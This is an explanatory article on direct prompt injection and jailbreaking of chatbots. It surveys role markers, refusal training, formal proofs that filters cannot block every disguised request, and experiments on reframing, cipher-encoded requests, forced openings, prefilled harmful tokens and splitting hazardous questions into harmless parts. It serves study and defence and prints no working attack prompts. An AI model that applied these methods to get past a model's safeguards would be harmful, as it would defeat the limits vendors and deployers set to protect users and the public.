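# Direct prompt injection against chatbots: how users get disallowed answers, and what it means for the organisations that deploy them

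## What direct prompt injection is, and how a chatbot comes to refuse

Direct prompt injection is input typed by a chatbot's user that makes the underlying language model depart from instructions or limits set by someone else. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. A chatbot usually involves two organisations. The vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and sets its safety rules. The deployer, such as a bank, an airline or a shop, builds a chatbot on that model for its own customers or staff. People generally call an attempt to get around the vendor's safety rules a jailbreak, though specialists disagree about how jailbreaks relate to direct prompt injection.

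The technique needs no programming skill. Suppose a kitchenware shop puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss only the shop's products. A visitor asks for a short Python program, and the chatbot declines. The visitor then says they need a program that converts ounces to grams to choose between two kitchen scales, and the chatbot writes it. The visitor wanted a program both times and changed only the stated purpose, which is called reframing.

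The restaurant chain Chipotle had a similar problem with its ordering chatbot, Pepper, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens*. Pepper drew attention online in March 2026 after software developers found that it would answer complex coding questions and write Python code as well as take burrito orders. The harm in such a case is small, probably no more than a larger computing bill for the deployer. But the instruction still failed, because of how instructions reach a model.

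### One sequence of text

When the visitor presses "send", the shop's software assembles a single text. It starts with the system prompt, which is the deployer's description of the chatbot's role and limits, then adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. The software labels each part as system instructions, a user's message or the model's own reply, using reserved symbols called role markers. At every turn, the model generates its reply by continuing this whole text, which is its only source for the shop's rules. The text also includes the chatbot's earlier answers, so once it has written the ounce converter, the next request for code follows an example of it writing code.

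NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. The comparison describes the flaw well but is little help in fixing it, because programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, and a language model has no separate input for data.

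A deployer also cannot count on the system prompt staying hidden, and a user who has read its restrictions knows what to argue against. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60 percent of system prompts for certain combinations of model and data.

Vendors train models to use the markers to rank instructions. The system prompt outranks the user's message, and text from a tool, such as a web page the model has fetched, should inform the answer but not be followed as an instruction. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate code enforces it. An operating system, by contrast, runs separate code that stops a user without permission from opening a protected file. A language model only tends to give more weight to text after one marker than to text after another, and its other learned tendencies can override this one.

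Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to see how much the markers contribute. They wrapped ordinary passages of web text in the markers of five roles in turn, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the internal activity which markers surrounded each passage. Since the words stayed the same from role to role, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. The researchers then ran the probe over a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has a separate marker for that reasoning.

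With all the markers in place, the probe rated the reasoning passages 85 percent likely to be reasoning, on average, compared with 3 percent for the user's turns and 5 percent for the chatbot's visible turns. When the researchers removed all the markers, the average for the reasoning passages fell only to 83 percent. When they then labelled the entire conversation as user text, the probe still rated those passages 85 percent likely to be reasoning and 2 percent likely to be user text. The model's internal classification of a passage depended far more on how it was written than on its label.

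Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, which slightly overstates their results. When they placed user-style text inside the markers for tool output, the probe's reading for "user" in one model fell from 99.7 to 87.6 percent and its reading for "tool" rose from zero to 9.3 percent, so the markers had a small effect. Also, what a probe detects in a model's internal activity may not drive the model's behaviour. The researchers partly address this weakness with 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70 percent when it measured the most. These attacks came through web pages rather than from the user, but the role markers are of the same kind.

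Earlier studies, which Ye and colleagues cite, had moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. The output alone could not show whether the model had failed to detect the role or had detected it and given it no weight. The probes suggest that the model had failed to detect it.

The kitchenware visitor wrote as a customer, without impersonating anyone, and gave a customer's reason. Confusion over who was speaking therefore does not explain why this worked. The explanation lies in what the model had learned to decline.

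### Where refusals come from

In its main training phase, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast quantity of internet text. After this phase, it has no particular tendency to refuse requests, and it continues a request for a poison recipe much as it continues one for a soup recipe. Further training, called refusal training, teaches it to turn some requests down. NIST describes the standard sequence using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

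To teach a chatbot to refuse, people first write a fairly small, careful set of example answers, and the vendor trains the model to produce answers like them. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal, so the model learns to refuse such requests as it learns how an assistant talks.

The next stage of training is preference feedback, in which people compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. The vendor uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It then adjusts the chatbot's model to generate text that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers favour refusals for dangerous requests and real help for safe ones, the chatbot's model becomes more likely to respond in those ways. This training can easily make the model too cautious, so that it declines legitimate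 requests because they resemble forbidden ones, which is called over-refusal.

Some vendors also write a document setting out what the model should help with, what it should decline and how it should decline. People or another model judge answers against this document, and the vendor trains the model on those judgements. This makes the vendor's policy more explicit and consistent than relying on the tastes of many separate raters would. Like the other training steps, it adjusts the model to make some continuations more likely than others.

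Training a model to refuse changes what it tends to say but leaves intact most of what it can say. NIST lists an attack that shows this, called fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone with access to the model's parameters removes the refusals by training it a little further. A chatbot's user has no such access and can only type, but similarly tries to find an input that overcomes the model's trained tendency to refuse.

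Further layers of protection surround the trained model. A deployer can use the system prompt to forbid subjects that the vendor permits, and can also wrap the user's input in tags and tell the model to treat the contents with care. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads the user's input, the chatbot's output or both, and blocks what it classifies as disallowed. Attackers can sometimes fool the classifier too, and NIST warns that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

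Only the system prompt could have stopped the chatbot from writing the Python program for the kitchenware visitor. Refusal training did not, because the vendor wants its model to write code and has trained it to do so well. A safeguard classifier built to catch weapons recipes would not flag a unit converter. The system prompt was a sentence or two of text at the top of the sequence, and it had to outweigh the model's thorough training in helping people who give sensible reasons.

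### Two limits with two owners

The visitor broke the shop's rule but none of the vendor's. The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse because in both, the chatbot says something it was not supposed to.

The vendor's safety rules concern harm and apply to every product built on the model, whether it serves a kitchenware shop or a bank. The deployer's limits apply to one chatbot. Some cover its role, meaning the subjects it may discuss and the tone it should take. Others cover its authority, meaning what it may offer, promise or agree to on the company's behalf. A user tested this second kind of limit by getting a car dealer's chatbot to agree to an absurdly low price.

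An early example of a broken role limit was harmless and involved no safety rule. In September 2022, Willison (2022), a software developer who writes widely about language models, passed on a user's remark about a Google chatbot that was supposed to stay on the topic of dogs. The user had found that one could ask it to talk about something else, as long as it mentioned dogs at the end so that the answer counted.

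A chatbot can also break the vendor's rules while keeping to its role. The kitchenware chatbot does this if it tells a customer how best to injure someone with a particular knife from the catalogue, because the conversation is still about the shop's products. A person who uses a vendor's model directly, with no deployer in between, may also get a forbidden answer, even though no shop's rules apply. One message can break both limits, as when somebody leads the kitchenware chatbot to a subject that is both irrelevant and dangerous.

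The distinction affects who can fix the fault. OWASP (2024), a non-profit foundation that publishes a widely used list of security risks in applications built on language models, advises that developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but that preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A shop can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain the vendor's model and will usually learn of a weakness in the model only after somebody has exploited it.

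### The terms and the dispute over them

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was asked to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to disregard that request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. Goodside then tried longer prompts that warned the model about trick directions in the text. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, and within the week Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained the term to hobbyist engineers. Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak* (2026) derives "jailbreak" from the jailbreaking of phones, in which owners remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The term's first use for chatbots is hard to date, but it became common in 2023, as users of ChatGPT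 traded ways round its refusals.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" developed separately and have never fitted together well. OWASP (2023) described direct injections as ones that "overwrite system prompts", which is inaccurate because the system prompt stays in the sequence unchanged and only loses influence. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, defines direct prompt injection more broadly, as any user input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether or not the user means it to. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols "entirely". Taken literally, "entirely" would exclude a user who extracts one forbidden answer from a model that still refuses everything else, but hardly anyone uses the term so strictly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk,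 Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection is still at the top of OWASP's list in the edition released in August 2026.

In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) objects to merging the two terms, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the definitions of both. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text from a user to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model itself. If nobody joined trusted and untrusted text, the attack is not prompt injection.

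By that test, the kitchenware visitor committed prompt injection but did not jailbreak the chatbot, and a person who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model with no system prompt has jailbroken it without prompt injection. In practice, vendors put their own system prompts in front of their consumer chatbots. Nearly every conversation therefore mixes trusted and untrusted text, so the test distinguishes fewer cases than it would otherwise.

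In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) gave up an earlier view that jailbreaking is a subset of prompt injection, after a discussion on X. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts that the discussion began when Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text and another participant doubted whether it was prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as distinct techniques, each of which can aid the other.

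NIST instead starts with who is attacking. Its broadest term, "direct prompting attack", covers any attack by the system's main user through queries. Within that category, a direct prompt injection adds the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt, while a jailbreak is meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. An attack can be either one or both. The kitchenware case is plainly a direct prompt injection by this definition. It may also be a jailbreak, because the restrictions NIST has in mind include those set by a deployer and those on output that is merely undesirable. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's message imitates a more privileged role.

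In what follows, direct prompt injection means any input typed by the user that makes a model depart from limits set by its vendor or its deployer. A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection that targets the vendor's safety rules. These definitions are closest to OWASP's usage, but drop the word "entirely". Willison would object that they count as injection some cases in which there was no trusted prompt to inject anything into. However, they make clear whose limit was broken. A success rate measured on requests for dangerous information is evidence about the vendor's rules, and a shop cannot simply use it to judge whether its chatbot will stick to saucepans or to the listed price.

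Indirect prompt injection causes the same departures through text that a third party wrote and the model reads in a document, web page or message, and the user is often the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to persuade the model, and the company whose name is on the chatbot is more often the one at risk.

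## Formal arguments that some disguised requests will always get through

Neither refusal training nor a system prompt makes any answer impossible. Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that some input will always produce a forbidden answer, however well the chatbot is engineered. Each proof depends on premises about the model, the filter or the user, and the debate is mostly about how well those premises fit a real chatbot.

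### A chatbot as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Language models learn from courteous text and vicious text, and can continue either. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore write a model's output as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. P₊ is the text's probability under a well-behaved component, and P₋ is its probability under an ill-behaved one. The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt, and refusal training reduces α.

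A prompt shifts the weights. The model produces whatever fits the text so far, so a sentence that the ill-behaved component would be much likelier to write moves weight towards that component. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components stay different enough for each such sentence to multiply the odds by a factor of about e^β. They also assume that the ill-behaved component behaves badly after any prompt. They then prove that a prompt exists which brings the model's behaviour to within a margin ε of the ill-behaved component's, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

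(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Suppose the ill-behaved component starts at odds of one to a million, and each sentence triples the odds. After 12 sentences the odds are 531,441 to a million, still short of even. A 13th sentence raises them to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved component. If better training makes the component a thousand times rarer, the user needs six more sentences, because the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of the component's rarity.

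The same reasoning applies to some common precautions. If the system prompt sets an example of good conduct, the user needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is roughly proportional to the length of the system prompt. The chatbot's refusals also count as well-behaved text, so a user who opens with a blunt request has to outweigh them later. If the deployer generates several answers and releases only the best-behaved one, the length of the prompt the user needs grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. In the example above, choosing from 100 answers adds about four sentences to the user's prompt.

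Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from it, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, generated sentences with the copy and fed these to the original. The original began producing similar statements after about three sentences, and a default system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence.

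The test concerned attitudes, and a model that adopts a nasty tone has not necessarily given anyone a correct recipe. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. The mixture equation proves little by itself, since one can split any probability distribution in two. The argument depends on the premise that the ill-behaved component stays both ill-behaved and distinct, and the trained copy tests that premise only roughly.

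### Whether training removes the ill-behaved component

The proof fails if α is zero. Su, Kempe and Ullrich argue in *Mission Impossible* (2024) that α will be above zero after the main training phase, because a model that imitates its training text well can also imitate the harmful parts. The argument would not apply to a vendor that removed those parts before training.

Refusal training comes later, and its effect on the component has to be found by experiment. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) measured how models respond as a prompt supplies more and more examples of some behaviour, and fitted a formula that uses the same kind of reweighting. They compared the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse with the version that had gone through only the main phase of training. The extra training had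 made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset but no harder to bring back with examples. The results were a little more encouraging for vendors in much smaller models trained on artificial text, where enough further training did suppress the unwanted behaviour, although larger models needed more of it.

One observed refusal also reveals little about α. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four small open models, which refused all of them when the software picked the most probable word at each step. They then followed the likelier alternative wordings and added up the probability of those that ended in a harmful answer. The total was 0.4 percent in two Qwen models and 21 percent in a Mistral model. All four models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

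*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet one requirement for harmful inputs and a different one for benign inputs. The proof treats the model as a very smooth function, whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere. A model that exactly met the requirement for harmful inputs would therefore have to behave the same way on benign ones. But a vendor does not need exactness, and the theorem does not limit how close a model can come to meeting both requirements.

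### Whether a user can find the prompt

Wolf and colleagues construct their prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component, which they acknowledge is not possible in real applications. Users have to find a working prompt some other way, and knowing how the vendor trained the model helps surprisingly little. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each of 25 training data recipes, from different random starting points. They then gave every model the same safety training and recorded which jailbreak prompts it failed to refuse. The results for two models trained on identical data had a correlation of 0.81, barely higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data. When the researchers repeated only the safety training, the correlation was 0.98.

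So which prompts work depends partly on chance in the individual training run. But a correlation of 0.81 is high, so a prompt that works on one model is worth trying on another.

Otherwise the user must proceed by trial and error, where limits on attempts matter. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries as

N = log(1/ε) / I

where ε is now the error rate that the attacker will accept and I is the information, in bits, that each reply gives away about the attacker's target. For an error rate of 1 percent the attacker needs about 6.6 bits in total. At half a bit per reply, that takes 14 queries. At a two-hundredth of a bit, it takes more than 1,300. In tests on seven models the number of queries followed this law closely. Revealing a model's reasoning or its word probabilities cut the median number needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

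A vendor that hides this information and suspends accounts after repeated violations can therefore make a successful prompt hard to find. This does not conflict with the mixture proof, which concerns the number of sentences in the successful prompt, not the number of failed attempts before it. But an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, and most of the work falls to whoever finds the prompt first, since someone who copies it from a forum may need only one attempt.

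### What a filter can decide from the text

Vendors also rely on safeguard classifiers and other filters, which have to judge what a text means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can do this reliably. The argument begins with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide from the text of any program whether it will behave in a given way. A filter that blocked every malicious program a chatbot might write and passed every harmless one would be such a procedure, so it cannot exist.

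Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and they offer a separate argument for outputs of limited length. A user can ask for the answer in a code that the filter does not know. Any harmless text could stand for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that must catch every encoded version of a forbidden text would have to block everything.

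This argument holds only if the model can apply the code without mistakes and the filter checks only the output. A filter that also checked the request might detect the instruction to use a code. Some codes also give the user no new information. If a code simply pairs "good morning" with a recipe, for example, a user who has the code already has the recipe.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule against all programs that would do harm when run does not. Any filter that catches every such program will also block infinitely many permitted texts.

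Their other results are less discouraging. If outputs have a maximum length, the number of forbidden texts is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general method will produce it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. For any pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing else. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that no customer will ever see, but attackers will look for those texts.

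Amer and colleagues also show that software can enforce rules on actions that it cannot enforce by checking text. No filter can read any given program and always tell whether it will delete a file, but software that monitors each action can block every deletion without blocking anything else. Similarly, a shop's payment system can block refunds above a limit, whatever the chatbot has written.

### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

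Glukhov and colleagues point out that even if a filter judged every answer correctly, a user could request harmless components in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, and the filter checks only one at a time. Even a model limited to two possible replies could leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time.

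However, the user must know how the parts fit together, so the method is most useful to someone who knows this but lacks the parts. A chatbot that can output the letters of the alphabet, for example, doesn't reveal a forbidden text, because only someone who already has that text can put the letters in the right order.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much a questioner can gain this way. They had a small model break hazardous biology and chemistry questions into innocuous ones, put these to a larger model guarded by a filter, and combine the replies. Their score reflects how much more confident the small model became in the correct answer. On the biology questions, splitting scored about twice as high as a standard automated jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one small model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another), and it set off the filter less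 often. Answering these multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a project, but criminals' chatbot logs show them splitting tasks in a similar way.

The same researchers prove that a vendor can cap the expected leakage over a fixed number of queries by randomly withholding some answers. This also denies answers to honest users, and the cap does little to limit an attacker who can open another account.

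### Filters weaker than the model

Filters have to be fast and cheap to run, so they usually do much less computing than the model they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can let disguised requests through, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Some problems are quick to create but take a known amount of computing to solve. If a user hides a request inside one, a model with enough computing time can recover the request, but a filter with much less cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

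The theorem shows that there are models which no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues designed such a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, though they add that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make it safe goes further than the theorem, which leaves open how well a filter can protect any particular model. The theorem also has little to do with ordinary reframing. The visitor who wanted help choosing kitchen scales hid nothing, and a filter could have checked the whole request without detecting anything to block.

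Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read the output, which applies even when the filter is stronger than the model. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the proof constructs both a new definition of harm and a new model. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Their result matters more when harm is harder to recognise, as in a long business plan that includes a subtle recommendation to exclude certain clients.

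The theorem about prompts does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that someone would then have to make the filter safe, and that the vendor might as well use it in place of the model. That is fair for a model nobody trusts, but a chatbot vendor could train a second copy of its own model solely to judge requests, and a request would have to get past both. The vendor would pay for the extra computing, and NIST's warning that a model and its filter may fail on the same inputs applies especially to copies.

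In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) assume that every harmful answer remains possible after training, and conclude that a limited filter must let some harm through. This holds only if the filter has to release one of the model's own answers, since a filter that always substituted a refusal would let no harm through. In their tests on a 120-billion-parameter model, one filter left 24 percent of answers harmful when it could query the model once, 12 percent with 16 queries and 9 percent with 64. They describe this as levelling off, but the rate was still falling. The tests also used keywords both to guide the filter and to decide which answers counted as harmful.

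Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose combining several models and withholding an answer when they do not agree enough, to guard against outputs whose danger no filter can detect. The risk then stays close to that of the safest models in the group, provided the safe ones tend to give overlapping answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method as too fragile and impractical to deploy, and offers a modified version. The paper describes a group in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones. Jailbreaks make that condition harder to meet, because the correlations Chang and colleagues found suggest that one prompt may work on most of the group.

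### A guarantee for a narrow chatbot

A shop's chatbot needs only a small range of text, which makes a positive guarantee possible. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, train a small guide model solely on text about the chatbot's subject. The main model drafts an answer, and the software compares the draft's probability under the two models. If the main model rates it far more probable than the guide does, the software discards it and tries again, up to T times, before declining. Whatever the user types, the chance of a particular answer y is then at most

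2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where N is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), G(y) is its probability under the guide, and k sets how large a difference the software tolerates. The user's prompt does not appear in the formula because the guide never sees it, so no rewording can influence the guide.

Suppose k is 5, with a single attempt and an answer of 100 tokens. If the guide gives each token of a Python program a probability of one in 1,024, the bound is 2^500 × 2^−1000, or 2^−500, which is effectively zero. If it gives each token of an answer about saucepans a probability of one in eight, the bound is greater than one and restricts nothing. Emde and colleagues calculate that a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted answer a year needs a bound of about one in a billion.

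The bound applies to one specific text at a time. Many different programs convert ounces to grams, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all unwanted answers is impractical. The guide also evaluates an answer without the question, so it may reject an unusual answer that suits an unusual request. It checks only whether an answer resembles its training text, so it would probably accept a promise to sell a saucepan for a dollar.

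## Experiments on why refusal training misses reworded requests

Even a guarantee that some successful prompt exists would not explain why users find one so easily, often by changing only the reason they give for asking. Since 2023, researchers have looked for an explanation in how vendors train models to refuse, and more recently in the models' internal activity.

### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal training misses some requests: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because a vendor trains its model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse dangerous requests. A user can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other aims, for example by asking for a reply that opens with enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model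 has been trained to follow it. Once the model has written the opening, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because people who agree enthusiastically seldom decline in the next sentence.

A stated purpose can create the same conflict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts requests "for educational purposes" in this category, because the purpose strengthens the model's tendency to help. The kitchenware visitor's story about scales probably had this effect too, although it overcame a system prompt rather than refusal training.

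Mismatched generalisation arises because the main training phase covers far more varied text than refusal training does. A model learns to read ciphers, unusual formats and many languages, but sees few or no refusals in some of them. It may answer a disallowed request in one of those forms because it has not learned to decline it there.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests taken or adapted from the two companies' safety tests. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

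The most useful tests compared a method with a near-copy that lacked the part thought to make it work. GPT-4 answered 22 percent of the requests when told to open with an enthusiastic phrase, 6 percent when told to open with "Hello!", and 3 percent when simply asked. It answered 25 percent when given rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and none when the rules instead encouraged apologies. These results fit the competing objectives explanation, but each test used 32 requests, so the differences are seven answers against two, and eight against none. The enthusiastic opening had no effect on Claude.

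To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers wrote requests in a standard computer encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read the encoding and answered 3 percent of the requests. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34 percent, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to this method.

However, encoding the request accounted for only part of this. GPT-4 answered 9 percent of encoded requests when it replied in plain English, and 34 percent when its reply was also in code. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written in its reply also influences whether it refuses.

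Claude refused every request that relied on role play, even a harmless one, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it specifically against role play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method worked. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how either vendor had trained its models, and they call their results "indirect confirmation".

### Whether later models bear this out

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the vendor trains the model to do, so more training of the same kind leaves the conflict in place. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but the researchers expected that a successor might.

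Models have since become much better at reading disguised text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to Claude models ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. On science questions wrapped in a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 lost 33 percent of its usual score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost less than 8 percent.

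This confirms the part of the prediction about capability. The study provides little evidence on whether refusal training has fallen behind, because it mainly measured how accurately models answered test questions, not how often they refused dangerous ones.

Recent evidence also supports competing objectives, though it comes from small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models with eight billion parameters refuse hazardous multiple-choice questions less often when they have to answer with a single letter. A model cannot phrase a refusal in one letter, so following the format conflicts with declining.

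Many researchers now use the two causes mainly as categories. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), for instance, sort attacks this way in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* to compare detection methods. Wide use of the categories doesn't show that the explanation behind them is right, and the encoded replies suggest that some methods fit both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough.

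### The first few words of an answer

Wei and colleagues' results suggested that a reply's opening has a strong influence on the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this directly. They took Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, two open models, and compared the version of each that had received refusal training with the version that had not. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and, at every token, compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

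D = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the probability of token w in the trained version, Q(w) is its probability in the untrained version, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two versions agree.

The divergence was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards. Refusal training had mostly changed how the models began their answers, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

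Opening with a refusal is enough to make a model appear safe. Llama with refusal training began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96 percent of 330 harmful instructions. Llama without refusal training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of them, but when the researchers wrote the first words of a refusal for it, that fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. It had learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

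Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that start to explain a burglary and then break off to refuse. Preference feedback does not correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has no harmful continuations to penalise. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to one in a thousand and leaves the second near one, harmful answers become rare, but they become likely again if something other than the model supplies the harmful first token.

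When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama went on to give harmful content 42 percent of the time, rising to 57 percent with 40 tokens. Some vendors have let software developers write the start of a reply this way. Someone typing into a shop's chatbot normally can't do this, but they can ask the model to begin its reply with particular words, as Wei and colleagues did.

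Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of this training, the answer began harmfully and switched to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
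| Computer-generated string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for choosing each token | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. But the computer-generated strings still worked on almost a fifth of requests, and someone able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its refusals. Qi and colleagues also warn that attackers may adapt. None of these tests used a plausible false reason for the request, and it is less clear that the extra training would help against one. A model can break off an answer only if something in the answer looks wrong, and a good enough false reason may make the whole answer look acceptable.

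Training methods have since improved, but standard training still has this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one.

### How close a refusal is to an answer

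A model that has learned mainly to open with a refusal may be close to answering even when it declines. The probability of harmful replies that Kapoor and colleagues added up in October 2026 measures how close. They call it harmful reachability, and for a prompt x it is:

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every harmful reply y

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 60 percent of the time and then always refuses. The other 40 percent of the time it starts with "Here", and 70 percent of those replies are harmful. Its harmful reachability is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. But a test that always uses the more likely first word will record a refusal every time.

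Kapoor and colleagues could not add up the probabilities of every possible reply, so they followed at most two likely tokens at each of eight steps. This gives up to 256 openings, which another model judged for harm. They left out the probability of all other replies, so the true total for harmful replies may be higher. Eight tokens is only a few words, hardly enough to contain a recipe, so the judge must often have been deciding whether a reply was starting to comply.

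The short openings were still informative. The researchers generated 100 full replies to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 in the four models.

The measure helps distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that cannot. Mistral 7B had a reachability of 21 percent when it refused, so it was still able to start answering.

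Low reachability on a plain request is a poor guide to what a model will do when someone rewords it, and does not necessarily mean that the model has little harmful content to give. When Kapoor and colleagues tried 18 stock rewordings of each request and took the highest score, the Qwen models rose from 0.4 to about 91 percent, above Mistral's 78 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.2 to 14 percent. Even a high score does not prove that the model can finish the task correctly.

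### Directions inside the model

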